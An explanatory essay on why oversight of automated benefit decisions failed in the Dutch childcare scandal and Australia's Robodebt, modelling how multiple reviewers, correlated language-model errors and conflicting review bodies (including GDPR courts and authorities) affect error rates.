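The Dutch government pays part of parents' childcare costs, and parents must pay the rest. The tax authority pays this benefit in advance and checks it later. Suppose childcare costs €10,000 a year, the benefit is €9,000, and a mother can prove that she paid only €800 of her €1,000 share. Under the strict reading of the law that applied until 2019, she would have had no right to any benefit for that year and would have had to repay the whole €9,000.

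Officials made the rule harsher. After a much-publicised fraud by a Bulgarian gang in 2013, a special team looked for childcare agencies that might be helping parents to cheat. It stopped the benefits of whole groups of parents because they used a suspected agency, then asked them for paperwork proving they were entitled. The tax authority also classed many parents as having acted deliberately or with gross negligence, which shut them out of affordable repayment plans.

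From 2013, officials also used a model that scored applications for risk, and they checked the highest-scoring ones by hand. For part of that time, the model factored in whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, so foreigners were more likely to be checked. But the model did not set the €9,000 debt, and the special team found its families through their childcare agency rather than their scores. Without the nationality factor, the model would have sent different families into the same ruinous procedure. An auditor who had tested only the algorithm would have missed the rule that did most of the financial damage, even though people often describe the case as an algorithm scandal.

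### Why the Dutch reviewers took so long

The Council of State, the highest Dutch court for benefit disputes, could have softened the rule at any time, but for years it confirmed that a parent who had not paid the full share was entitled to nothing. Its rulings were public and lower courts generally followed them, so the strict reading spread through the whole system. On 23 October 2019 the Council held instead that the law allowed the tax authority to reduce a benefit proportionally. Under that reading, the mother in the example would have to repay about €180. In 2021 the Council acknowledged that it had kept to the strict reading for too long.

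It had ruled for one of the special team's families much earlier, in March 2017. Within days Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax authority, wrote a memo concluding that the authority had acted reprehensibly towards the whole group of families and should compensate them. A finding in one case is supposed to reach the others this way, but managers did not follow her advice, and the memo became public only in 2020.

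The Dutch Ombudsman did better than the Australian one. In his August 2017 report, *Geen powerplay maar fair play*, he examined the treatment of 232 families who had used one childcare agency, found it disproportionately harsh and recommended compensation. He could not order it, and the families got nothing until an advisory committee supported their claim in November 2019. The report also covered only one operation, although the tax authority was treating clients of other agencies in much the same way.

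In July 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the tax authority had used people's nationality in unlawful and discriminatory ways, including in the risk model. It fined the tax authority €2.75 million in December 2021. But the data protection authority enforces privacy law, which did not cover whether a missing €200 should cost a family €9,000.

A parliamentary inquiry was the first review to cover all the institutions involved. Its report of December 2020, *Ongekend onrecht* ("unprecedented injustice"), criticised officials, ministers and the courts, and also criticised parliament for passing such an unforgiving law. The government resigned a month later. The inquiry could not change any debts, but it made leaving them in place politically very difficult.

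Auditors played little part in exposing either scandal, although they are well placed to examine a system before anyone complains. In 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit tested nine algorithms the government used and found that six did not meet basic requirements.

### Which links failed

| Link | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | First-tier rulings against averaging were private | Rulings were public, but most of them spread the strict reading |
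| Duty to comply or appeal | DHS accepted defeat case by case and did neither for everyone else | The tax authority did not extend the March 2017 ruling to similar families |
| Pattern detection | Neither department had a system for studying rulings | A legal adviser and the Ombudsman saw the pattern in one group of families |
| Power to stop the system | Tribunal and Ombudsman had none; the government stopped after conceding in court | The Council of State could change the reading of the law but waited until 2019 |

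Publishing the earlier rulings would probably have shortened Australia's Robodebt scheme, because claimants could have cited them and journalists could have counted them. In the Netherlands, publication helped much less because the court that published the rulings had misread the law, and the lower courts that relied on its reading all made the same mistake.

A duty to comply or appeal would have helped more in Australia than in the Netherlands. The Australian program could have continued during an appeal while a higher body decided which tribunal members were right. This answers the objection that a government cannot be expected to halt a national program whenever one member disagrees with it, particularly when 114 rulings went the other way. In the Netherlands, an appeal would have gone to the same court that had insisted on the strict reading. Parents there needed someone who could say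 that the rule was intolerable even if it was the law, and the Ombudsman and parliament were better placed to do that than a judge.

### Repairs since the scandals

Australia replaced its old tribunal with the Administrative Review Tribunal in October 2024. The founding statute requires the new tribunal to publish rulings that contain significant conclusions of law or have significant implications for government policy. Its president can send an important question to a special panel, whose decisions other members must take into account. The president is also supposed to inform ministers of systemic problems found in the tribunal's cases. A revived Administrative Review Council monitors the wider system of appeals.

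Agencies must now use their best endeavours to help the Ombudsman with an investigation, and proposals for ministers must include any legal advice on whether the law needs to change. The National Anti-Corruption Commission was told in February 2026 that the government had carried out both sets of reforms. These rules would have made it harder for Wilson and Withnell to act as they did, although someone willing to mislead an ombudsman may also be willing to breach a duty to help.

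The agencies have been slower to change. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) examined four that account for most tribunal cases, including Services Australia, the successor to DHS. None had a public strategy for learning from rulings, and only two had an agency-wide one. In many cases the agency sent in its documents but did not attend the hearing. Agencies learned particularly little from cases they settled. The Ombudsman recommended giving senior managers quarterly figures on overturned decisions, settlements and withdrawals. The tax office has gone further. For many years it has run a formal programme of test cases, which lets it find out what the law is before applying a doubtful reading to everyone.

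The new tribunal still cannot order an agency to change a program, and an agency may decline to apply a ruling to other people. Another unlawful method, income apportionment, spread people's earnings over days they had not worked. It was used from 2004 to 2020, and the Ombudsman did not find it unlawful until 2023, according to the University of Sydney's *The ghost of robodebt* (2025). In August 2024 the old tribunal cast doubt on the way DSS was recalculating the affected debts. In October DSS announced that it would instead review them according to its own interpretation of the law. Both the ruling and DSS's refusal to follow it were public, which was an improvement on Robodebt, but this did not get anyone's debt recalculated.

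The Netherlands changed the benefit law in 2020 so that the tax authority could take hardship into account. Since 2023 the data protection authority has also had a department that coordinates the supervision of algorithms.

### What Australian critics say is still missing

Carney argues in his lecture that the reforms have repaired remedies for individuals but do not deal adequately with harm to large groups. His best example is the Targeted Compliance Framework, which suspends the payments of jobseekers who do not meet their obligations. Parliament had changed one of its penalties from automatic to discretionary, so that officials would have to consider each person's circumstances first. In August 2025 the Ombudsman found that nobody had programmed the change into the computer system. The system also counted a 28-day deadline from the day a jobseeker failed to make contact, rather than the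 day they were notified. This put an estimated 310,000 people at risk of losing their payments.

Appeals would have been a poor way to find these faults. In one quarter the framework suspended payments 194,670 times, while only about 50 people lose their payments permanently in a typical quarter. Few people will go to a tribunal over a suspension that may end within days, even if it leaves them unable to buy food. The Ombudsman and the consultancy Deloitte found the problems by examining the system directly, and Carney suspects that such reviews work better against systemic injustice than more law does. The Ombudsman's 2017 report counts against that view, because it examined a whole system and approved it. The duty to assist investigations may make that less likely to happen again.

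Others want the law to set conditions that an agency must meet before it switches a system on. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme asked the government to consider a common legal framework for automated decisions, with a clear route to review, plain explanations, and business rules and algorithms that independent experts can examine. The government consulted the public from November 2024 to January 2025 (Attorney-General's Department, *Automated Decision-Making Reform*, 2025). *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies* (Pollock, 2026) reports that the government was still promising to develop a framework in July 2026.

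Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill on 7 September. In *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), she complains that the framework "still doesn't exist" and that vulnerable people are suffering because of the delay. In April, in *Safeguards are urgently needed to prevent a robodebt repeat* (2026), she had called for risk assessments before launch, notice to everyone an automated decision affects, and independent oversight. According to a machine-written summary on the parliamentary tracking site OPAX, *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), the bill would also generally stop agencies from automating discretionary judgements, which is what went wrong with the jobseekers' penalties.

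The Royal Commission also suggested a body to monitor and audit automated decisions, but did not recommend giving it the power to suspend a program. If the body found another scheme like Robodebt, it would still have to persuade a minister to stop it or wait for an affected person to sue, as Amato did.

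## How additional reviewers change error rates and behaviour

The Royal Commission into Robodebt suggested a monitoring body, which would join a tribunal and an ombudsman that had both failed to stop the scheme. Another reviewer may catch errors that the others missed, but it can also overturn correct decisions. If it works from the same records, it may add little except delay.

This applies to shared oversight, in which reviewers answer the same question, as the internal reviewer and the tribunal do in the housing benefit case.

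### How many reviewers must agree

Suppose each of n reviewers catches a wrong decision with probability d and overturns a correct one with probability f. Suppose also that their mistakes are independent, so if one reviewer misses an error, the next is no more likely to miss it.

If any one of n reviewers can overturn a decision, a wrong decision survives only when all of them miss the error, which has probability (1 − d)ⁿ. The chance that at least one reviewer overturns a right decision is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. If all n must agree before a decision changes, a wrong decision survives with probability 1 − dⁿ, and the reviewers overturn a right one with probability fⁿ.

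The table applies this to reviewers who each catch 70% of wrong decisions and overturn 5% of right ones.

| Rule | Wrong decisions that survive | Right decisions that reviewers overturn |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 30% | 5% |
| Any one of three can overturn | 2.7% | 14.3% |
| Two of three must agree | 21.6% | 0.7% |
| All three must agree | 65.7% | 0.01% |

If any one of three reviewers can overturn a decision, very few wrong decisions stand, but almost three times as many correct ones are overturned as with a single reviewer. Requiring all three to agree nearly eliminates mistaken reversals but leaves almost two-thirds of wrong decisions in place. An office that requires both a supervisor and a finance officer to approve every correction therefore makes it harder for people with a good case to get a wrong decision changed, even though more people check each file.

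In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, the economists Sah and Stiglitz (1988) compared three rules for how organisations approve or reject projects. In a polyarchy any one member can approve a project, in a hierarchy every level must approve it, and in a committee a set number of members must. The analysis also applies to review if we treat overturning a decision as equivalent to approving a project.

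The best rule depends on the ratio of right to wrong decisions, multiplied by the harm of a mistaken reversal relative to the harm of leaving a wrong decision in place. For the reviewers in the table, letting any one of them overturn a decision is best when this product is below about 1.4. Requiring two to agree is best between 1.4 and about 62, and requiring all three is best above that.

If officials check every decision and 2% are wrong, there are 49 right decisions for each wrong one. Two reviewers should then have to agree to overturn a decision, unless wrongly denying someone rent money is more than about 35 times as bad as paying someone who does not qualify. Appeals are different because people mostly contest decisions they think are wrong. If half of the contested decisions are wrong and both mistakes do equal harm, any one reviewer should be able to overturn a decision. Staged appeals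 work roughly this way for someone who appeals every loss.

Each further stage of review corrects fewer wrong decisions. Suppose 1,000 people appeal and half of the decisions against them are wrong. The first reviewer corrects 350 wrong decisions and mistakenly overturns 25 right ones. If everyone who loses appeals again at each stage, the second reviewer corrects 105 and mistakenly overturns 24, and the third corrects 32 and mistakenly overturns 23. A fourth would correct nine and mistakenly overturn 21, so it would be worth adding only if leaving a wrong decision in place does more than twice as much harm as overturning a right one.

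In this example the overturn rate falls from 38% at the first stage to 11% at the third, even though the reviewers are equally good. A low overturn rate at a later stage, such as the 3% at Medicare's independent review entity, is therefore weak evidence that the reviewer defers to the insurer.

Stages also take fewer reviews than a panel, because people who win do not go on to the next stage. In the example, three stages would take about 2,100 reviews, while a panel of three would take 3,000. Sah and Stiglitz put the cost of reviewing at the centre of their analysis, since an organisation that could review for free could reach perfect decisions just by adding reviewers. Sah (1991) makes the same point about an engineering theorem that shows how to build a completely reliable system from unreliable components. The system needs infinitely many components, and so an infinite budget.

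All these figures hold only if everyone who loses at one stage appeals to the next. If half of them give up after each loss, 18% of the wrong decisions survive three stages instead of 2.7%. Neither percentage includes wrong decisions that were never appealed.

### Errors that reviewers share

Reviewers often make the same mistakes because they share data, tools or assumptions. These are called common-cause errors. For example, the official, the internal reviewer and the tribunal might all rely on the same outdated payroll record. Dutch parents who went to a different lower court usually faced the same strict interpretation of the childcare law.

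Suppose all reviewers react alike in a share b of cases, either all catching the error or all missing it, and judge independently in the rest. If any one of them can overturn a decision, a wrong decision survives with probability b(1 − d) + (1 − b)(1 − d)ⁿ. With b at 0.3, three of the reviewers above let through 10.9% of wrong decisions, compared with 2.7% if they always judged independently. A hundred of them would still let through 9%, because in the shared cases they catch no more errors than one reviewer would. Reducing b to 0.1 would help more, cutting the share that the original three let through to 5.4%.

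This version still gives the group a 70% chance of catching an error in the shared cases. If the file contains nothing to contradict the payroll record, the chance may be close to zero. If 30% of cases are like this, three reviewers will miss about 32% of wrong decisions, and adding more reviewers of the same file will hardly reduce that share.

### Different AI models make similar mistakes

Review bodies may come to share tools as well as records. An official could use a language model to summarise the woman's file, and the tribunal's staff could use another company's model to check the city's reasons. The second model provides an independent check only to the extent that its mistakes differ from the first model's.

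Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

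The overlap can be greater in legal work. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) put 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but an office that does not already know the answer cannot tell which model to believe. Some of the hardest questions depended on a document that nobody had given the models, much as the housing benefit case depends on a job record that nobody had updated.

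Another measure of the overlap is the number of independent judges that would be equivalent to the panel. If the average correlation between the errors of k judges is r, that number is k / (1 + (k − 1)r). Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. An unlimited number of judges with that correlation would be equivalent to only about 2.6.

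The nine-member panel was right on 72.0% of items, about the same as its best member. Nine independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%. When all nine members agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. The right answer was defined as the one most of 100 people had chosen, so some answers counted as wrong may be defensible readings of an ambiguous sentence.

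Kohli estimates that panels of people are about twice as independent as the models. The estimate uses answers drawn at random from the pool of 100, so it does not reflect colleagues who share the same training and manager. Reviewers in a benefits office might be considerably less independent.

### Whether it helps to choose models from different companies

The evidence on mixing models is less clear. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and prompts to judge product labels for online shops, and found them equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. The judges' errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. The panel still outperformed each of its members, and the paper concludes that adding a new model family helps much more than adding a new prompt.

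Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) are less hopeful in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, which studies pairs of models that judge the same claims. If the two models accept a false claim with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, both accept it with probability p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)). When p₁ = p₂, this is the common-cause formula for two reviewers with ρ in place of b. The measured correlations can therefore serve as rough estimates of b, and they suggest that the 0.3 in the earlier example is not pessimistic.

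The formula also shows why mixing model families may achieve little. Two reviewers who each miss 30% of errors both miss 16.6% if the correlation is 0.36, and 14.5% if it is 0.26. If each reviewer misses only 15% and the correlation stays at 0.36, both miss 6.8%. Gorbett and colleagues found a similarly small effect from mixing families in practice. With one method of reading the models' internal activity, pairing different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

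Particular pairs differed far more than that, with shared errors ranging from 0.5% to 29% of false claims. An agency choosing a second tool should therefore test it alongside the first. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which is about software security, likewise argues that independence must be measured for each pair, not inferred from the organisation chart. It cites an engineering standard that requires an independent checker to be technically, managerially and financially separate from the developer. A tribunal has its own managers and budget, but it lacks technical independence if it uses the city's AI tool.

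Testing review tools in pairs is not enough when three or more check the same case. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that correlations between pairs of models do not determine how often all the models in a group fail together. All 67 models failed on 17 of 330 maths problems, or 5.2%, more than twice the share that the pairwise correlations predicted. On 79 multiple-choice science questions, there was essentially no question that every model got wrong, but when Chen removed the answer options, every model failed on ten of the same questions. These numbers are small, but they suggest that a multiple-choice test could make review tools look more independent than they are when they have to write out their own reasons.

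None of these experiments involved benefit claims, and people still take part in most reviews. More accurate models will also make fewer errors in total, even if they share more of them. But the results imply that if the city's tool and the tribunal's tool both indicate that the woman has a job, their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement between two separate investigations would be. Asking her former employer would provide more evidence than running a third model.

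Gorbett and colleagues offer an inexpensive check that agencies can use without knowing the right answers. Staff can ask each tool to assess a claim and its opposite, such as "she had a job in March" and "she had no job in March". If both tools accept both claims, they share an error. The check misses tools that are consistently wrong, as they would tend to be if they relied on an outdated record.

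### Landau's case for overlap and Sagan's warning

We have assumed so far that each reviewer is as careful in a group as alone. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) allows that an organisation's structure may change the errors its members make, as well as how those errors combine. The 1988 paper mostly sets aside the effect on members' own errors.

Martin Landau, a US political scientist, made the classic argument for overlap in 1969. He thought that duplication, which government reformers tend to treat as waste, could make a reliable system out of unreliable parts. Schillemans and Bovens, in *The Challenge of Multiple Accountability*, summarise the condition for this, which is that the channels must be different and independent so that each can compensate for the others' flaws. A tribunal that hears the woman testify meets the condition better than one that only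 rereads the city's file.

Scott Sagan, a US political scientist who studies nuclear safety, warned that people check less carefully when they know that others are also checking. An official might approve a doubtful decision to stop a benefit because the claimant can appeal, and the tribunal might then trust the decision because an official had already reviewed it. Evidence that single reviewers often defer to a machine makes it plausible that reviewers would also defer to each other.

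If any one of three independent reviewers can overturn a decision, each one's catch rate would have to fall from 70% to about 33% before more wrong decisions survived than with a single careful reviewer. If the three react alike in 30% of cases, a fall to about 43% is enough. Landau's argument therefore holds even if independent reviewers become much less careful, but only for smaller declines in care if they are not independent. Smaller declines can still waste most of the benefit. Three independent reviewers who each catch half of the errors let through 12.5%, more than four times as many as three careful ones.

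### What happens in agencies that answer to several bodies

Schillemans studied nine Dutch executive agencies in *Redundant Accountability* (2010). They had to account for much of the same conduct to boards and professional evaluators as well as to a ministry. This took time and money, but the study found that it also made unwanted behaviour more likely to be discovered, made ministries less dependent on what the agencies chose to tell them, and allowed the overseers to represent conflicting values.

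Schillemans and Bovens describe five Dutch agencies, two of which handled social security. Each had a supervisory board that the ministry appointed but could not instruct. Board members spent an estimated 50 to 100 hours a year on the job, and their fees came to about €100,000 per agency. Ministry officials valued the boards as an early warning system, and one said that a negative opinion from a board would be a very serious signal.

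Landau's argument requires independent channels, but the boards were hardly independent. Their secretaries worked for the agencies, and the boards relied largely on the agencies' reports. They judged each agency by its own plans and tended to side with the agencies against the ministry. Interviewees insisted that the boards had influence but struggled to give convincing examples. The ministry won every conflict with a board that the researchers found.

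The boards could still contribute a different point of view. When large numbers of cattle and wild horses died in a nature reserve during cold winters, politicians demanded explanations from the State Forest Authority, even though Parliament itself had ordered people not to intervene there. The authority's board accepted that policy and pressed the authority to explain it better to the public.

Interviews and minutes are good evidence of how overseers understand their work, and could show that two of them rely on the same report. They cannot show how many errors an additional overseer prevented, because nobody knows what would have happened without that overseer. The boards studied also reviewed strategy, budgets and operations, so the studies provide little evidence about whether a second official would spot a single incorrect fraud score.

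*Conflictual Accountability* (Schillemans, Overman and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of agency heads in Australia and six European countries, with 496 complete responses from 1,096 invitations. Almost all respondents felt accountable to many bodies for their most important task. Just under half thought these bodies wanted different things, and the rest found them largely in agreement. An agency can therefore have many overseers without facing contradictory demands.

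Agency heads who reported conflicting demands also reported more meetings with outside groups and more questions from their ministries. More senior people represented the ministry at their meetings, and the heads attached more importance to understanding all sides of an issue. The differences were statistically significant but small, accounting for about 4% of the variation in these behaviours that remained after allowing for country, type of agency and task.

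This is some evidence against the fear that conflicting demands paralyse an agency, but the survey measured only what agency heads perceived. Important or controversial agencies may attract both more conflict and more meetings, and Schillemans and colleagues cannot rule out that the meetings came before the conflict. Reading more reports also does not necessarily reduce mistakes. For example, the head of a benefits agency could study every side of a policy while the agency's software kept using outdated payroll records.

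In an experiment reported in *Dissecting multiple accountabilities* (Aleksovska and Schillemans, 2022), 270 Dutch regulators read realistic descriptions of a work situation. The descriptions varied in how many bodies the regulators had to answer to and whether the demands on them conflicted. Both factors affected how likely the regulators were to seek help and to procrastinate. Conflicting demands, which can also come from a single body, had the stronger effect.

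Merging two review bodies would therefore do little for an official if the merged body kept making both sets of demands. The result also suggests that delay is a harm the error formulas leave out, since a claimant whose rent is due suffers from a postponed decision as well as from a wrong one. But the regulators were responding to an imagined case and may behave differently at work. Seeking help could also be the right response to a difficult file. The experiment did not measure whether the regulators reached correct decisions, so it does not directly test Sagan's warning.

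A benefits office could use files with planted errors to test how a second review affects officials' work. It would tell a random half of its officials that a second body will check their decisions, tell the others that their decisions are final, and compare how many errors each group catches. If the second body then reviewed the same files without seeing the first results, the office could also estimate how often officials and the second body miss the same errors. Suppose each misses 30 of 100 planted errors. If their misses were independent, both would miss about nine of the same errors. If both miss 15 of the same errors, the correlation between their misses is about 0.29. The planted errors would have to include some that reviewers cannot detect from the file alone, such as a job that has since ended, or the test would leave out the mistakes that reviewers are most likely to share.

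## What happens when review bodies disagree

Separate review bodies usually cannot settle a disagreement by voting, as a panel of three reviewers can, because each body issues its own ruling under its own law and nobody counts the rulings together. The woman whose housing benefit stopped could get one ruling that the city acted lawfully and another that it did not. Whether that is a problem depends on why the rulings differ.

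### Three kinds of disagreement

Two review bodies may answer the same question differently. In April 2019, a shareholder known in the court papers as BE questioned the directors of a Hungarian company at its general meeting. He later asked for the sound recording, but the company sent him only the parts in which he spoke. BE thought the GDPR entitled him to the directors' answers as well. The Hungarian data protection authority rejected his complaint, but a civil court ruled, in a judgment that became final, that the company had infringed his right of access to his personal data. The authority and the court applied the same law to the same facts, so one of them was wrong.

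Two bodies may also answer different questions, and then both can be right. In 2011 Belgium's postal regulator fined bpost, the national postal company, €2.3 million because it thought bpost's discounts for bulk mail discriminated between customers. The next year the competition authority fined bpost about €37.4 million for the same discounts because they squeezed out the intermediaries that collect mail from several senders. A Brussels court annulled the first fine in 2016 after finding no discrimination. The ruling did not refute the competition authority's finding, since a discount that treats customers alike can still drive competitors out of a market. Similarly, a tribunal might find that the woman did not qualify for housing benefit in March, while the data protection authority finds that the city had no right to use her payroll record. She would lose the money for March, and the city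 would still have to change its practice.

In the third kind of disagreement, two bodies issue orders, and obeying one means disobeying the other. Suppose the data protection authority orders the city to delete the payroll records, while a court hearing the woman's claim for compensation orders the city to keep them as evidence. This is probably rare, and the bodies can often avoid it. The GDPR's right to deletion has an exception for data needed for a legal claim, so the authority could change its order and require the city to keep the records but restrict access to them.

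Opposite findings do not usually lead to opposite orders. The Hungarian authority declined to act but did not forbid the company to release the recording, so the company could obey the civil court without disobeying the authority. People outside the case were worst served, because other shareholders who wanted recordings, and their companies, would not have known which reading of the law applied.

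### How sound findings can add up to a contradiction

Review bodies can also reach contradictory conclusions as a group even when each one reasons well. Suppose a city's decision to stop a benefit is valid only if the city used the data lawfully and gave adequate reasons, and three bodies examine both points.

| Body | Were the data lawful? | Was the reasoning adequate? | Does the decision stand? |
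|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tribunal | Yes | No | No |
| Ombudsman | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Most of the bodies accept that the data were lawful, and most accept that the reasoning was adequate. If both are true, the decision is valid, yet most of the bodies find it invalid. Both the city and the woman could therefore truthfully claim that a majority supports them.

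Lawyers call this the doctrinal paradox, and it was first studied in courts where several judges vote on one case. Christian List and Philip Pettit's *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002) proves that, when questions are linked as they are here, no voting procedure that meets three conditions can always give a complete and consistent set of answers. The procedure must accept any combination of views, as long as each participant's own views are consistent. It must count all participants equally. It must also settle every question by the same rule, using only the votes on that question.

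The table gives a proof for three bodies. Exactly two bodies support each of these statements: the data were lawful, the reasoning was adequate, and the decision does not stand. A procedure that treats bodies and statements alike must therefore accept all three statements or reject all three. Accepting them all is a contradiction, and so is rejecting them all, because the decision would then stand even though the data were unlawful and the reasoning was inadequate.

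The listed demands cannot all be met. If the bodies decide by premises, they vote separately on the data and the reasoning, and those two votes determine the outcome. The decision in the table then stands, although two of the three bodies think it should be annulled. If they decide by conclusion, they vote only on whether the decision stands, and they annul it without an agreed reason. The city could then rewrite its reasoning to satisfy the tribunal, and the ombudsman could still object to the data.

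A lawmaker could also choose divided oversight, which gives each question to a single body. The regulator would judge the data and the tribunal would judge the reasoning. Their answers could not contradict each other, but nobody would correct a body that got its question wrong.

These methods also differ in how often they reach the right outcome. Suppose that each body judges each question correctly 80% of the time and that their mistakes are independent.

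| Method | Sound decisions that stand | Decisions with one defect that stand |
|---|---|---|
| Three bodies vote on each premise | 80.3% | 9.3% |
| Three bodies vote on the conclusion | 70.5% | 6.9% |
| One body judges each premise | 64.0% | 16.0% |

Voting on the conclusion is harsher on the city, because a body that wrongly finds either defect will vote to annul. It lets slightly fewer defective decisions through than voting on the premises but annuls many more sound ones. If sound and defective decisions are equally common, it is the better of the two only when leaving a defective decision in place does more than four times as much harm as annulling a sound one, which is plausible when someone faces eviction. In this example, giving each question to one body lets the most defective decisions through and annuls the most sound ones, though a specialist might well be right more than 80% of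 the time.

Real review bodies seldom hold a vote like this, but the problem arises when a minister or a later court has to act on three separate reports and can choose whichever way of combining them gives the result they want. A law that makes the outcome depend on several findings should therefore specify in advance how to combine them.

### When a complaint and a lawsuit cover the same facts

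BE challenged the Hungarian authority's refusal before a second court. Hungarian law did not bind that court to the civil judgment he had already won, so it could have agreed with the authority and contradicted that judgment. The court asked the CJEU whether one route took priority. It suspected that the authority should take priority, because having to follow any civil court that ruled earlier would weaken a body that the GDPR requires to be independent.

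The GDPR grants the right to complain to a supervisory authority and the right to sue in court "without prejudice" to each other, so a person may use both at once, and each body decides for itself. The Court of Justice held in *Nemzeti Adatvédelmi és Információszabadság Hatóság* (2023), case C-132/21, that neither route has priority. The regulation coordinates authorities in different countries, and courts in different countries, but it has no such rule for an authority and a court in the same country.

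Each member state must therefore write its own rules. Those rules may not treat GDPR claims less favourably than similar domestic ones, or make the rights excessively difficult to use. The Court of Justice accepted that contradictory judgments would create legal uncertainty and weaken people's protection, but it left Hungary to sort out the relationship between its two courts. Hungarian law, as the judges had described it, kept the two routes separate, so BE's case was largely where it had started, with no rule for resolving the contradiction.

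Austria's data protection authority tried to prevent conflicting rulings by rejecting a complaint because the civil courts already had the matter. A doctor had sued in November 2017 after the company that ran a rating website refused to delete her data, and she complained to the authority in July 2018. Lexxion's *Data Protection Insider, Issue 156* quotes the authority's reasoning that it would otherwise "have to rule on the same question" as the civil court. An administrative court upheld the rejection on the separate ground that she had complained too late, and Austria's Supreme Administrative Court then referred the case to the CJEU.

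On 18 June 2026, in case C-414/24, the CJEU ruled that an authority may not reject a complaint merely because a court case on the same matter is pending, even if the court has already given a judgment that is not yet final. Fritz and Duschnig (2026) explain the reasoning in *Parallel, not exclusive*. A pending lawsuit does not remove the authority's duty under the GDPR to handle complaints and to act if it finds an infringement that its powers can remedy.

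The ruling also deals with the risk that the deadline for complaining passes while a lawsuit is pending. Under Austrian law, a person must complain within one year of learning of an incident and within three years of the incident itself. Suppose the authority rejects a complaint because of a lawsuit, and two years later the court dismisses the lawsuit on a procedural point. By then it may be too late to complain again, and neither body will have decided whether the company broke the law. The authority cannot know in advance whether this will happen.

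The CJEU accepted that avoiding contradictory rulings is a legitimate aim. If national law allows it, an authority may pause its own proceedings until the court case is over and then take the judgment into account. The *Opinion of Advocate General Richard de la Tour* (2025), written to advise the CJEU before it ruled, made a similar recommendation that the authority suspend the complaint instead of rejecting it. It also described coordinating the two routes as an obligation of the member states. Lawyers' summaries of the judgment use milder wording, such as the statement in McCann FitzGerald's *Parallel remedies under the GDPR* that states "may" introduce such mechanisms.

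### Why the Austrian authority cannot simply wait

Austrian law offers no clear way to do what the CJEU suggested. An Austrian authority can normally pause a case when its decision depends on a preliminary question that another body will answer. If a benefit depended on whether two people were legally married, for example, the benefits office could wait for a court to decide that question and then apply the answer.

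The doctor's case was different because the civil court and the authority had the same main question to decide, whether the website had to delete her data. The court's answer would not have bound the authority, so the authority did not legally need it to decide the complaint. Austria's data protection statute also contains no general power to pause a complaint because of a lawsuit. Fritz and Duschnig read it as suspending certain deadlines when an authority has already paused a case on some other legal basis, or while authorities in different countries are cooperating.

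Austria's constitution makes the courts independent of the executive at all levels, and in the past this separation was the reason for keeping the authority out of matters before the courts. Since June, the authority can no longer reject a complaint on that ground while the lawsuit is unfinished. Unless parliament changes the law, the authority will generally have to investigate while the court is hearing the case, and the two may disagree.

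An authority that waited for the civil court would have done nothing for about six years. The doctor complained in July 2018, and the judgment was still not final when her case reached the CJEU in 2024. Even after waiting, the authority could have disagreed with the court, because a duty to take a judgment into account is weaker than a duty to follow it.

Ireland has no formal mechanism either. According to McCann FitzGerald, the Irish data protection authority tells the public that it "may have to suspend or conclude" its examination of a complaint if continuing would interfere with a court case. Suspending the examination is consistent with the new judgment. But if "conclude" means closing the complaint only because a lawsuit is unfinished, that is probably inconsistent with the judgment.

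### When two authorities apply different laws

Conflicts are easier to settle where one body ranks above the other and can give it instructions. The European Data Protection Board, on which the national data protection authorities sit, can issue binding decisions when those authorities disagree about a cross-border case, and the EU courts can review the Board's decisions. The Irish authority went to court after the Board directed it to broaden an investigation, and the EU's General Court sided with the Board in January 2025, according to Mondaq's *Signposts from Luxembourg*. The CJEU confirmed in February 2026 that companies can also challenge the Board's decisions, according to National Law Review's *EDPB Binding Decisions Can Be Challenged Directly by Organizations Before EU Courts* (2026).

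Authorities that enforce different laws have no shared hierarchy to settle their disagreements. In February 2019 the Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority, prohibited Facebook from combining users' Facebook data with data from its other services and outside websites without the users' consent. It found that Facebook had abused its dominant position, and its reasoning relied on a breach of the GDPR. But the Irish data protection authority leads the supervision of Facebook under the GDPR, and Facebook's owner, Meta, argued that a competition authority had no power to rule on data protection.

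The CJEU decided in *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21, July 2023) that a competition authority may find a breach of the GDPR if it needs that finding to establish an abuse of a dominant position. It must first check whether the responsible data protection authority or a court has already ruled on the same or similar conduct. If so, it may not depart from that ruling, though it can draw its own conclusions under competition law.

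The competition authority must consult the data protection authorities if it is unsure what an earlier ruling covers, if they are already investigating, or if nobody is investigating but it suspects a breach. It may then have to wait for their decision. They must respond within a reasonable time, and if they do not object or do not reply, the competition authority can go ahead. The Bundeskartellamt had contacted the German and Irish authorities before its decision, and they had not objected.

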